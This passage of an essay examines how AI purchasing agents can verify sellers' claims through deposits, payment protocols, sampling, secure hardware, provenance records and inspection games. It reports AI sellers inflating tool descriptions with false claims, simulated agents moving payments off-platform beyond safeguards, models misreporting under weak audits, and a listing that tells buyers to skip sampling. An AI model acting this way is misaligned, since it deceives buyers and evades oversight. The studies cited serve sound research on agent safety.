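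The experiment can't show that deposits make sellers honest, because the sellers were scripted. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025), the published conference version, presents the experiment as evidence about deception by AI agents, but the working paper describes no seller that could change its strategy in response to the deposits. The working paper does report fewer false claims in the market with deposits, with a note that this result still needs statistical testing. Mehta also worked on TruthMarketTwin, so independent researchers have yet to repeat either result.

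### What a staked claim needs to work

In both experiments, quality was either high or low, buyers always learned which after paying, and the arbiter never made a mistake. Real purchases are harder to arbitrate, and the same payoffs show how much this matters.

A deposit deters cheating only if buyers can discover the lie. In TruthMarketTwin, cheating gains a seller an extra $2 per item, so the deposit must be more than $2/*p*, where *p* is the share of false sales that buyers catch and challenge. For an $8 item, the deposit must exceed $8 if buyers catch and challenge a quarter of false sales, $20 if they catch one in ten, and $200 if they catch one in a hundred. No refund could reach the last two amounts, so staked claims have an advantage when lies are hard but not impossible to detect. Buyers almost never catch false credence claims, so no practical deposit would be large enough to deter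 them.

Buyers also have to challenge false claims. In the simulation, a challenge cost $1 and won $8, so it was clearly worthwhile. But no human arbiter would examine something like the £0.25 service-history digest for less than the digest's price. Agents can do the paperwork cheaply, and software could settle disputes over things it can measure, such as missing records.

Larger deposits make false challenges more tempting. A dishonest buyer who pays $1 for a chance at an $8 deposit profits on average if the arbiter upholds more than one in eight false challenges. With a $20 deposit, the threshold falls to one in twenty. An agent could challenge every purchase automatically, and honest sellers would then lose deposits too. If they lose a share *q* of their deposits, then with an $8 deposit, honesty earns sellers more than cheating only when *p* − *q* is more than 1/4. Large deposits therefore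 need an accurate arbiter. Requiring challengers to put down a deposit that goes to the seller if the challenge fails may also help, though it would discourage some genuine challenges.

The arbiter's honesty matters as much as its accuracy. A seller about to lose $8 would gain by bribing the arbiter with any smaller amount. Mehta and colleagues want juries of users to decide disputes by anonymous vote, and the Chinese food delivery service Meituan already uses such juries for complaints. But if the jurors were AI agents, they would share blind spots, making a large jury less useful than it looks, and a seller could secretly run some of the jurors.

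Finally, each sale needs its own deposit. If one deposit of $8 covered a whole listing, a seller who cheated 20 buyers would gain an extra $40 and lose only $8. The seller could even have a fake buyer win the challenge first and recover most of the deposit.

### What payment protocols prove

An arbiter needs a reliable record of what the seller promised and what it delivered. Agent payment protocols could provide one, but so far they mainly establish that the buyer's agent had permission to spend the money.

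Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most elaborate. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves either a specific purchase or a set of limits, on a screen that no language model controls. An agent acting within those limits signs the final order itself. The seller checks a signed "checkout mandate" covering the items. The payment provider, and the card network if there is one, check a "payment mandate" covering the money. The card network therefore checks the authority to pay, not the quality of the goods.

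Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard to AP2, the seller also signs the checkout, and that signature is included in the document the buyer's side signs, so neither can easily deny the terms later. If the checkout describes some sheets as organic cotton, this proves that the seller made the claim, which would be useful to an arbiter, but not that the cotton is organic. AP2 also leaves the contents of the checkout open, so the claim that persuaded the agent may not appear there, and its specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes.

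Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard that the payments company developed with OpenAI and Meta. Under this standard, the seller receives a payment token that works only for that seller and for a particular amount and checkout session. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* makes the seller responsible for refunds and chargebacks, which are card payments that the buyer's bank reverses after a complaint. The buyer therefore has roughly the same protection as in an ordinary card purchase.

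x402 lets software pay for a web page or a file with digital dollars in the same exchange in which it requests it. In the basic scheme, the payment is final, although extensions can add escrow and refunds. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional record that is meant to help with disputes. The signed offer contains the address of the resource, the price, the payment details and an expiry time. The receipt contains the address of the resource, the payer, the network and the time. The documentation presents the receipt as proof of delivery, but the seller's own server issues it automatically after a successful response. A server that sent an empty table of food prices would issue the same receipt as one that sent the right table.

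| Protocol | What it proves about the buyer | What it proves about the seller's claim | Who handles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user approved the purchase or its limits | The seller signed the checkout, including any claim written there | Left to others, with the signed records as evidence |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment token fits this seller, amount and checkout | Nothing about its truth | The seller, through refunds and chargebacks |
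| x402 with signed offers and receipts | The payer authorised this payment | The seller's server offered a price and later responded | Left to others, unless an extension adds escrow |

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated prover to examine these three protocols and a fourth, the Machine Payments Protocol. It derived 18 security properties, such as that one payment should have only one effect and that every charge should have prior authorisation. None of the 18 concerns whether a seller's description is true. The analysis also found 40 previously undocumented problems in how the protocols meet these properties. In one, an x402 server can deliver a file before the payment is final and then lose the payment.

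A better record would require little new technology. The seller could sign its specific claims together with a digital fingerprint of the delivered file, which would change if anyone altered the file. The design by Mohammadkhani and colleagues already includes part of this, since the seller signs an offer describing the goods and the buyer's authorisation refers to that exact offer. If the signed record also included the fingerprint, an arbiter could confirm that the crop photographs in dispute are the ones the seller delivered, have an expert relabel a random sample and compare the result with the promised 95%.

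## The case for inspection before payment

Supporters of inspection want buyers to be able to check sellers' claims before paying. An expert could relabel a random sample of the crop photographs as easily before the sale as after it, and then there might be no dispute for an arbiter to settle. A buyer who has checked a claim doesn't need the seller to have a reputation to lose or a deposit at stake, so inspection works even when the seller is a stranger making a single sale. Inspection mainly addresses adverse selection and does little about moral hazard.

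### Arrow's paradox

A buyer who inspects information before paying may no longer need to buy it. Suppose a vendor offers, for $200, to tell a restaurant chain which wholesaler has the cheapest tomatoes. The chain cannot judge whether the name is worth $200 without hearing it, and once it has heard the name it has no reason to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this "a fundamental paradox" in the demand for information.

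Arrow thought buyers might rely on a rough guide, such as what similar information had been worth in the past. That puts them in the same position as Akerlof's buyers, and Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, expect such a market to collapse in the same way.

The paradox disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over how the information is used. Data licences rely on such rights. For example, a firm would break the terms if it trained a model on photographs it was only allowed to inspect. But the seller would first have to discover the breach, and Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect something so intangible. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) describes the same conflict in the market for AI training data, where sellers fear copying and buyers want to assess quality before they pay.

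The paradox is less of a problem for large datasets than for single facts. Three hundred of the ten thousand crop photographs are only 3% of the product, and a model trained on them alone would probably be poor. A seller can show that many and still have a product to sell, and the buyer can learn a good deal about the claims that a sample can test.

### Which claims can a buyer check?

A file can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) scored a public dataset of 303 heart patients from the Cleveland Clinic. Only six cells were empty, no rows were duplicates and every value was plausible. The paper could not score accuracy, because that would have required the clinic's own records. Invented records for 303 patients with plausible ages and blood pressures could have earned the same scores.

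A dishonest seller could also raise such scores easily without disclosing how. Darapaneni and colleagues, who documented their change, raised completeness to 100% by filling the six empty cells with the most common value in each column, although the clinic had never recorded values for those cells.

| Claim about a dataset | How to check it before paying | Does it stay unverifiable after purchase? |
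|---|---|---|
| Size and format | Count the records and test them against the promised format | No |
| Duplication | Compare all the records with one another | No, although altered copies are harder to find |
| Accuracy | Compare a random sample with a trusted source or with new observations | Only if there is nothing to compare it with |
| Freshness | Compare the latest entries with current facts, since a seller can change the dates in a file | Rarely |
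| Provenance | Ask the named source, or check records signed by people other than the seller | Often |
| Consent and rights | Have an auditor contact some of the patients or rights holders | Usually, without such an auditor |
| Exclusivity | Search for other copies on sale | Yes, because a search can disprove the claim but never prove it |

Foorthuis (2026) says in *Data Quality Assessments* that verifying accuracy requires something that can count as the truth, such as an official register or a fresh observation of some of the same people. An agent buying historical food prices could compare a few dates with prices published elsewhere. Without a reference, it can still look for contradictions, such as a person under 18 who holds a driving licence. The international standard quoted in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines consistent data as free from contradiction,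 so a file with a twelve-year-old driver is inconsistent. Darapaneni and colleagues' argument that a single file cannot be inconsistent with itself therefore seems too strict. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that the data is accurate, because software that invents records can also keep them consistent.

Exclusivity is the hardest claim in the table to verify. The seller keeps a copy of everything it sells and may offer the same data through several channels. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the data broker LexisNexis lists data on Snowflake's marketplace and also sells directly to customers. This is legitimate, but a buyer promised the only copy could not tell from the file whether another customer had it. The promise is even less reliable in markets for stolen data, where no court would enforce it.

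### How many records to check

If a share *d* of the records are defective, a random record is sound with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* random records are all sound with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one defect is therefore 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the buyer needs to check this many records:

| Share of records that are defective | Random records needed |
|---|---|
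| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the defect rate. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 299 records are enough whether the dataset has ten thousand photographs or a million. Small samples are therefore likely to reveal widespread faults but not rare ones. If one photograph in ten thousand contained hidden instructions for the buyer's model, a sample of 299 would miss it 97% of the time.

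One defect doesn't always disprove a seller's claim. The seller of the crop photographs promised that at least 95% of the labels were correct, so up to 500 could be wrong without breaking that promise. The buyer has to estimate the error rate, which takes more records than finding one error. Suppose it relabels 300 random photographs and rejects the dataset if 22 or more labels are wrong. A dataset with exactly 5% errors would fail about 5% of the time, and one with 10% errors would fail about 95% of the time.

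The agent checking the labels also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct labels, it has an 83% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 59 correctly labeled records. Approving incorrect labels is more dangerous. If the seller produced the labels with the same model that the buyer uses to check them, the agent will repeat some of the model's errors and approve labels that a botanist would reject.

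Sampling is also a weak test for duplicates, because a duplicate shows up only if both copies are in the sample. If the ten thousand photographs include 500 duplicated pairs, a random sample of 299 contains a complete pair only about 36% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that every record is equally likely to be in the sample, so it fails if the seller chooses the sample. If half of the ten thousand labels are wrong, the seller still has 5,000 correct ones to show, and the buyer could examine 299 or 2,995 of them without finding an error. Darapaneni and colleagues write that a score based on a convenience sample "says little about the population". The free preview attached to a data listing is usually this kind of sample, so an agent should treat it as an advertisement that also shows the data's format.

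The buyer can choose the sample without first receiving the whole file. The seller numbers the records and publishes a digital fingerprint of each. The buyer's agent then picks 299 numbers at random, and the seller sends those records. The agent checks that they match their fingerprints, and after paying, it checks the rest. The seller has to publish the fingerprints before the agent picks, or it could correct only the 299 requested records. The agent can also find exact duplicates, because their fingerprints are identical, but changing one pixel is enough to hide a copy.

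A dishonest buyer could exploit this procedure by requesting a different sample from each of many accounts, collecting most of the dataset for free. The seller can prevent this by showing everyone the same sample, provided that someone else picks the numbers after the seller has published the fingerprints.

### Agents that inspect and forget

A sample is no help when the product is one fact or a short report. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the buyer's agent read everything before deciding and then forget whatever it doesn't buy, which human buyers cannot do.

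The Information Bazaar is a simulated market in which a buyer's agent posts a question and a budget on a bulletin board. Sellers' agents search their documents and reply with quotes, each containing the full text of a passage and its price. The buyer's agent compares the passages and pays for the ones it selects, and the rest are erased from its memory. It can use what it has bought to ask follow-up questions, then writes an answer for its owner using only the purchased passages.

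Rahaman and colleagues compared AI agents that could read passages before buying them with agents that saw only the titles of the papers and their sections. The passages came from 725 research papers about language models, and the agents had 110 questions to answer. A model had written each question from one passage, called the "gold" passage. Reading the passages made GPT-4 about 17 percentage points more likely to buy only the gold passage. The gain was about 18 points for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. In the full market, GPT-4 judged answers written by Llama 2 agents and tended to prefer those from agents that had inspected passages before buying. Without inspection, the answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about $50 of its simulated money.

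The agents' decisions also changed with the order of the options, and GPT-3.5 would buy two rewordings of the same passage unless it first simulated a debate between a thorough buyer and a thrifty one. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may well choose better.

In the experiment, inspection helped the agents judge whether a passage was relevant and worth its price, which a reader can see from the text. A purchasing agent also needs to know whether the passage is true. The experiment did not test this, because every passage came from a genuine paper and no seller tried to deceive anyone. Reading an invented table of food prices in full would not reveal that someone had made it up.

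Forgetting may also be incomplete. If an agent reads a report on a supplier's finances and then abruptly cancels an order with that supplier, its owner has learned the main point without paying. In the simulation, the marketplace controlled the agents' memories, so sellers would have to trust whoever ran it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, identify a further problem, which is that a seller can profit by leaving out information even when everything on sale is true. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises the estimate to 40%, and a second, added to the first, lowers it to 20%. Suppose the event is a supplier's bankruptcy, the first piece is a missed loan payment and the second is that the bank has already agreed to a delay. A buyer who inspects only the first piece thinks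 the risk is 40% and will pay more for it than if it knew about the delay, so a seller who knows both earns more by leaving out the second.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let the agent buy information about the information it is considering. Before paying for the news of the missed payment, the agent can invite other sellers to add context, inspect their offers in the same way, and repeat this to a fixed depth. It also has to remember what it buys. In another of their examples, an agent learns that raw legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. If it discards the second fact after using it to judge the first, it will avoid legumes and eat rice, which is less healthy. They prove that an ideal reasoner who has not yet seen the offers would prefer their procedure to any other that relies only on purchased information. They have also built a working server for it. The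 procedure requires someone who knows the missing context and is willing to sell it, which is more likely for a company's finances than for a private dataset.

### Secure hardware

A seller who doesn't trust the marketplace to erase its data could rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Schlegel and Sun list three guarantees: outsiders cannot read the data inside, nobody can alter the program or the data, and the hardware can issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running.

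Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, use this hardware as a kind of automatic non-disclosure agreement:

1. The buyer and the seller each load an agent into the sealed environment. The buyer gives its agent a maximum price.
2. The seller's agent shows the information to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate.
3. If both agents accept, the buyer receives the information and the seller receives the money.
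4. If either agent walks away, the environment deletes the whole session.

Suppose the information is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 to the seller alone. In the paper's model, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70 and gains 30. Without the hardware, the seller reveals nothing and each side loses its 30.

The hardware itself is imperfect. Researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring the processor's memory timing or access patterns. *zk-Agreements* (2025), a design for confidential contracts, assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting each secret among several providers. Suppose a provider that steals has a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose $100,000. A single provider has no reason to steal a secret worth less than $100,000. If three must cooperate to steal it,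 the chance that none is caught falls to one in eight and they have to share the proceeds, so they have no reason to steal a secret worth less than $2.1 million. This assumes that the thieves are the providers themselves and that each one's chance of being caught is independent of the others'. An outside hacker who finds a flaw in a chip that all three use might never pay the penalty.

More fundamentally, a sealed environment doesn't make the documents inside it true. Stephenson and colleagues model mistakes by the buyer's agent as random errors, as likely to be too low as too high. A lying seller would push every error upwards. The maximum price would still limit the loss, and the agent could run the same tests inside the environment as outside it, but on the full dataset. However, deletion makes some frauds harder to prove. If the buyer gets only the final agreement and the goods, an arbiter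 will have no record of what the seller's agent said to win the sale. The environment should therefore also release a signed copy of the seller's claims when a deal goes through.

Agents would also have to understand what an attestation means. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act as sellers' agents negotiating over an invention and scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the agents were told that the environment was not secure, and 0.45 when they were told without proof that it was. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the ten models revealed less after seeing one. A failed attestation cut it to 0.09. None of the agents was in a secure environment, and the attestation was only a tool's answer of true or false. Even so, the result is discouraging for verification by agents, because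 an unproven claim of security raised disclosure almost as much as a successful attestation did.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a seller show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data seller could prove that its file has ten thousand rows, that no two are identical and that every date falls in 2026, before the buyer sees any of it. The proof has to refer to the file's fingerprint, or the seller could prove these things about one file and deliver another.

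The proof shows that the file has a certain property, but not that its contents are true. An invented table can have ten thousand distinct rows with valid dates. Proofs are more useful when someone else has already vouched for the contents. For example, if a bank signs a company's full accounts, the company could prove that the signed accounts show revenue above $1 million without revealing the rest.

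Stephenson and colleagues add that a buyer may not know what to ask. Their example is a machine that can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. The buyer expects a forklift and receives an elephant, which fits the proven description but needs 40 gallons of water a day. Asking about every property that might matter is slow, and each proof takes computing time. A proof can also reveal valuable information, because rivals who learn that a process works know it is worth looking for. An agent that inspects the whole product in a secure environment would at least notice that it is an elephant.

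### Signed provenance records

Provenance covers where data came from, who has handled it and under what rights. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish it from lineage, the narrower record of how each step of processing changed the data. In OpenLineage, an open standard for such records, software reports each step as it starts and finishes, naming the datasets it read and wrote. Darapaneni and colleagues' record for the heart patients links the "clean" table to the raw one through a step that filled in missing values. A later user can learn from it that six of the values were never observed.

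In a fuller record for the crop photographs, an agronomist might report taking a picture on a particular farm in May, a labelling firm might report identifying the disease in June, and the seller might report removing blurred images in July. If each of them signs their entry along with a fingerprint of the files, the buyer can tell who made each statement and whether anyone has changed it since. Some cameras can sign a photograph as they take it.

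A signature doesn't make a statement true, so a record in which the seller signs every entry is no more reliable than the seller's own advertising. The record is more useful when the signers are independent and would suffer if they were caught lying. An agent should also look for gaps between the entries and get each signer's public key, which it needs to check the signature, from somewhere other than the seller's listing. Even a complete chain of valid signatures can't correct a false first entry. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will sign a photograph of a leaf on a screen just as it would sign one of a real leaf.

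A hospital's signature on a set of medical records can prove only that the hospital says its patients consented. An auditor with lawful access could check by contacting 59 randomly chosen patients. If 5% or more of the patients had never consented, the auditor would have at least a 95% chance of reaching one of them. The buyer would then rely on the auditor's honesty instead of the seller's, which helps only if the auditor is independent.

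### Certificates, laboratories and serial numbers

An agent buying physical goods depends even more on third parties. It should first check that any certificate is real. A copy attached to the listing is just another claim by the seller, so the agent should look up the certificate's number on the issuer's own website. It should also confirm that the product, batch and date match, because a farm's organic certificate doesn't show that a particular sack of beans came from that farm.

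Laboratory reports have the same weakness as samples chosen by the seller. A seller who sends its best bottle of olive oil for testing may get an accurate report that doesn't describe the other bottles. The seller can also send the same oil to several laboratories and publish only the best result. If an honest laboratory mistakenly passes a bad batch 10% of the time, a seller who tries ten laboratories has a 65% chance of at least one pass. The buyer can avoid both problems by having someone take a random item from the shipment and send it to a laboratory of the buyer's choice. This costs too much for a single bottle, but little compared with the price of a full container. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) has its buying agent inspect only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

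A serial number connects an item to a record that the seller didn't write. A buyer can look up the £9,000 hatchback's identification number in registries of write-offs and unpaid loans, or use a phone's number to check whether its owner has reported it stolen. The lookup proves that an item with that number and history exists, but not that the seller has it, because a counterfeiter can print one genuine number on a thousand fakes. The maker can spot this if it counts how often buyers look up each number. A chip that responds to a new cryptographic challenge each time is harder to copy than a printed number, but someone could still refill a wine bottle that has a genuine chip.

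Sellers often choose and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Far fewer of these plants received false passes, and they also cut their pollution.

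A marketplace for agents could copy this arrangement by charging every seller a testing fee, choosing the laboratory itself and publishing failures as well as passes. Otherwise, an agent should find out who paid for a certificate and what the certifier would lose if the certificate were false. A laboratory that earns $200 per test from a seller with a thousand mislabelled bottles has little to gain from failing them, unless passing them would make other customers stop trusting its reports.

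## The case for a buyer that chooses what to check

Laboratory tests, auditors and samples all take time or money, so a purchasing agent cannot check every claim and must choose which ones to check. No institution makes that choice for it. A reputation system leaves the agent to decide how far fifty small sales should count towards a large order. Escrow protects a buyer only until the buyer confirms delivery, and a dishonest seller loses its deposit only if somebody challenges the claim. AI agents "relocate rather than eliminate" the difficulties of trading with strangers, according to *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*.

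*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* describes a safeguard that did little because the buyers did not use it. In the paper's simulated markets, sellers also advised customers on what they needed. The safeguard was a rule that stopped sellers from charging for work they had not done. With it in place, customers could have guessed whether a seller would recommend a small repair or a large one by comparing its profit on each. The AI customers held out for low prices instead.

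### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a dataset costs 70. If the seller's claim about it is true, it is worth 100 to the buyer, who gains 30. If the claim is false, the dataset is worth nothing and the buyer loses 70. A check costs 2, catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and the agent buys only if the check raises no alarm. Compared with buying unchecked, the average gain from the check is:

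(chance the claim is false × detection rate × loss avoided) − (chance it is true × false-alarm rate × surplus forgone) − cost of the check

If 80% of sellers are honest, the check adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 70 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 30 − 2 = 9.4 on average. Buying unchecked would gain 10 on average, so the check nearly doubles the value of the deal. If 99% are honest, the same check loses about 2.9. It breaks even when about 5.4% of claims are false.

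At 99% honesty, about 85% of alarms would be false, so even after an alarm the chance of a false claim would be only about 15%. Buying is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 30%, so the agent should buy whatever the check shows. It should therefore skip the check and save the 2. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents that rely on stored information. In its example, an agent saved a delivery address sixty days ago. The agent can send routine papers there without asking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

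The loss from a false claim can be smaller than the price if the buyer can get a refund, or much larger if the buyer builds a product on bad data. This table shows the average gain from each choice when 20% of claims are false. Declining always gives 0.

| Loss if the claim is false | Buy unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (refunds succeed four times in five) | 21.2 | 20.5 | Buy unchecked |
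| 70 (no refund) | 10 | 19.4 | Check |
| 500 (bad data also damages a product) | −76 | 10.8 | Check |
| 2,000 (bad data ruins the product) | −376 | −19.2 | Decline |

In the top row, the agent has to work out that the refund guarantee makes the check unnecessary. In the bottom row, the check misses too many false claims to make the purchase safe, so the agent shouldn't pay for the check. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, when checks are imperfect, the best choice moves from going ahead, to checking, to declining without a check as the loss from a mistake grows. They also built a gate that applies this principle to an agent's actions. In tests, the gate spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and both approved every safe action and no harmful ones.

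### Sellers respond to checks

The rule treats the share of false claims as fixed, but whether sellers lie depends on how often buyers check. If 99% of sellers were honest, every agent following the rule would stop checking. Lying would then become profitable, and more sellers would lie until checking became worthwhile again.

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications including arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. Suppose the check is perfect and still costs 2. A seller earns 20 from an honest sale, 60 from an undetected fraud and nothing from a detected one.

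- If buyers check a share *c* of offers, fraud earns 60(1 − *c*) on average. This equals the honest 20 when *c* is 2/3.
- If a share *f* of offers is false, a check saves the buyer 70*f* on average. This equals its cost of 2 when *f* is 2/70, or about 3%.

Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when buyers check two thirds of offers and about 3% of offers stay false. With the imperfect check from the earlier example, buyers would have to check about three quarters of offers, and about 5% would stay false. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows more generally that some cheating and some checking persist when inspectors can miss violations.

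The share of false offers, 3%, depends on the buyer's costs and not on the seller's. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argued that harsher penalties reduce the amount of policing and leave the amount of crime unchanged. In the example, if a caught seller also lost a deposit of 40, buyers would need to check only 40% of offers, but 3% would still be false. Halving the cost of the check would halve the share of false offers. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that Tsebelis's argument holds in some cases but not in others, so it is safer to treat it as a warning than as a general rule.

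A buyer does better if it can commit to a checking rate in advance, which von Stengel calls "inspector leadership". If it always checks 70% of offers, fraud earns only 18 on average, so every profit-seeking seller is honest. The checks cost the buyer 1.4 per offer, leaving it with 28.6, compared with about 27.1 without the commitment. A deposit of 40 would lower the checking rate needed to keep these sellers honest to slightly more than 40%.

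Commitment is difficult because the agent has to keep checking sellers who are almost certainly honest. An agent that applied the rule afresh to every purchase would skip those checks, and the deterrent would disappear. The agent's operator should therefore set and publish a minimum checking rate and have software randomly pick which offers to check. A company that runs a million purchasing agents could do this credibly, but one household's agent probably buys too little for any seller to care about its policy.

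Random selection matters because sellers could otherwise learn to write listings that attract no checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied a similar problem in which language models chose how truthfully to report on themselves. Models that could see the payoffs mostly left things out when the chance of an audit depended on their report, and mostly told the truth when it did not. In a simulation of 600 cases, a 10% minimum audit rate that ignored the report was enough to make truth the best choice 98.4% of the time. Models that had to work out the incentives themselves were truthful much less often, so sellers may not respond to a checking policy unless someone explains how it affects them.

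*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) also found little misreporting among AI agents when an auditor checked 30% of the time, even though cheating was still profitable on average. This is weaker support for random checks than it seems, because something other than the expected penalty must have restrained the agents, as it did the GPT-4o sellers in TruthMarketTwin.

### Free-riding on other buyers' checks

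In a market with many buyers, each would like someone else to do the checking. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) analyses this problem in financial markets. Traders who pay for research buy when an asset is cheap and push its price towards its true value, so other traders can learn from the price for free. If the price reflected everything the informed traders knew, nobody would pay for research, but without research the price would reflect none of this information and research would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know.

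Purchasing agents face the same problem when they treat a seller's popularity as evidence. An agent might see that nineteen others have bought a dataset and assume some of them checked it, when all nineteen had made the same assumption.

Free-riding also prevents checks that would benefit buyers as a group. If 20% of claims are false and the dataset costs 70, a perfect check is worth 14 to each buyer. If the check costs 20, no single buyer will pay for it, even though it is worth 280 to twenty buyers together. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) proposes that later buyers pay early ones for their findings. A computerised broker would work out who should try a product first and set the payments. An efficient scheme of this kind can have any two of a balanced budget, equal prices for everyone who does the same thing, and voluntary participation, but it cannot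 guarantee all three.

Buyers can keep sellers honest with much less checking if they share their findings. Suppose twenty agents are about to buy copies of the same dataset, and any of them can warn the rest before they pay. A fraud succeeds only if all twenty skip the check. If each agent checks with a probability of 5.5%, the chance that at least one checks is slightly more than two thirds, enough to make honesty more profitable than fraud. The twenty agents together spend about 2.2 on checks, compared with about 27 if each had to check two thirds of the time.

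Sharing findings works only if the seller delivers the same file to everyone, so each finding should include the file's digital fingerprint. The agents should also use different models or methods, since copies of one model would miss the same faults. And somebody has to check the findings, because a rival could report a fault that doesn't exist. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a design for paying traders who share evidence, in which AI judges filter out dubious submissions and transaction fees are expected to cover the cost.

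The simplest solution is for a company that runs many purchasing agents to pay for one check and pass the result to all its customers, but it would have little reason to share the result with competitors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms left to themselves will keep such information private, and that governments should pay for certified datasets, public registries of outcomes and open formats for audits.

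### What the agent should do

Reading sellers' descriptions more carefully cannot replace checking them. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran ten real tools advertised as sources of Amazon data to learn which could answer each of 360 questions. AI sellers, told only to get their tool chosen more often, then rewrote the tools' descriptions over many rounds. Sellers on all five models tested added claims that their tools did not meet. Buyers did about as well as before with four of the models, but with the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another until the descriptions looked alike. The buyers' success rate then fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

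The buyers in that experiment saw only the descriptions. If the marketplace had published its own records of what each tool returned, as Tang and colleagues recommend, the buyers could have spotted the false claims. To avoid such losses, a purchasing agent should do seven things.

1. Treat everything a seller writes as a claim and never as an instruction. If a listing for crop photographs tells approved buyers to skip sampling, the agent should note that the seller discourages sampling, and then take a sample.

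2. Look for evidence that the seller does not control. Before subscribing to a data tool, an agent could ask it three questions whose answers it already knows. One of the tools in the Amazon experiment was a database of seller contacts that could answer none of the 360 questions. It won customers only in rounds when its description presented it as a source of product data, and a single trial question would have exposed it.

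3. Scale checks to the stakes, which are not the same as the price. A free table of drug doses deserves more checking than a $50 set of stock photographs. Repeat purchases also justify more checking than their price suggests. A $5 weekly feed costs $260 a year, so a $10 check of the first delivery is easily worthwhile if later deliveries come from the same source.

4. Prefer a payment that the buyer can recover. If 5% of claims are false and refunds succeed 60% of the time, a refundable payment of 70 saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 70 = 2.1 on average, so the agent should accept up to that much in extra fees. It also has to avoid giving the protection away. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, simulated second-hand markets in which agents sometimes confirmed deals before delivery or before inspecting the goods. In a market of 100 agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they recorded 321 such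 cases in 30 simulated days. Agents also asked to move conversations or payments off the platform, where its safeguards would not apply.

5. Keep a record of the listing, the checks, the reasons for buying and the outcome. If a feed of food prices turns out to be wrong, this record becomes evidence in the dispute. It also shows the agent how often claims of that kind are false, a figure it needs for the rule. Checks of suspicious offers alone would make that figure too high, so the agent should estimate it from its random checks.

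6. Ask the owner when an important claim cannot be checked. An agent buying medical records might report that the seller says every patient consented, that it found no independent auditor, and that a smaller audited dataset costs $300 more. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent should decline. Back in 1999, Avery and colleagues expected software to recommend expensive purchases such as cars and leave the decision to its owner.

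7. Rate and dispute truthfully. An agent that relabels 300 crop photographs and finds 12 errors should publish that result and add that it did not check who took them. It should not demand a refund, because the seller promised 95% accuracy and the sample suggests 96%, even if a careless arbiter might grant one. Marketplaces should pay for a rating whether it is good or bad. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with one another would encourage collusion and discourage unusual opinions, as Avery and colleagues point out.

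Some of these behaviours can conflict with an owner's short-term interests. A false dispute can be profitable, and an honest rating mostly helps strangers. An agent trained only to save its owner money might learn to file false disputes and neglect honest ratings, so whoever trains it has to reward truthful ratings and disputes separately.

### Cost, delay and new sellers

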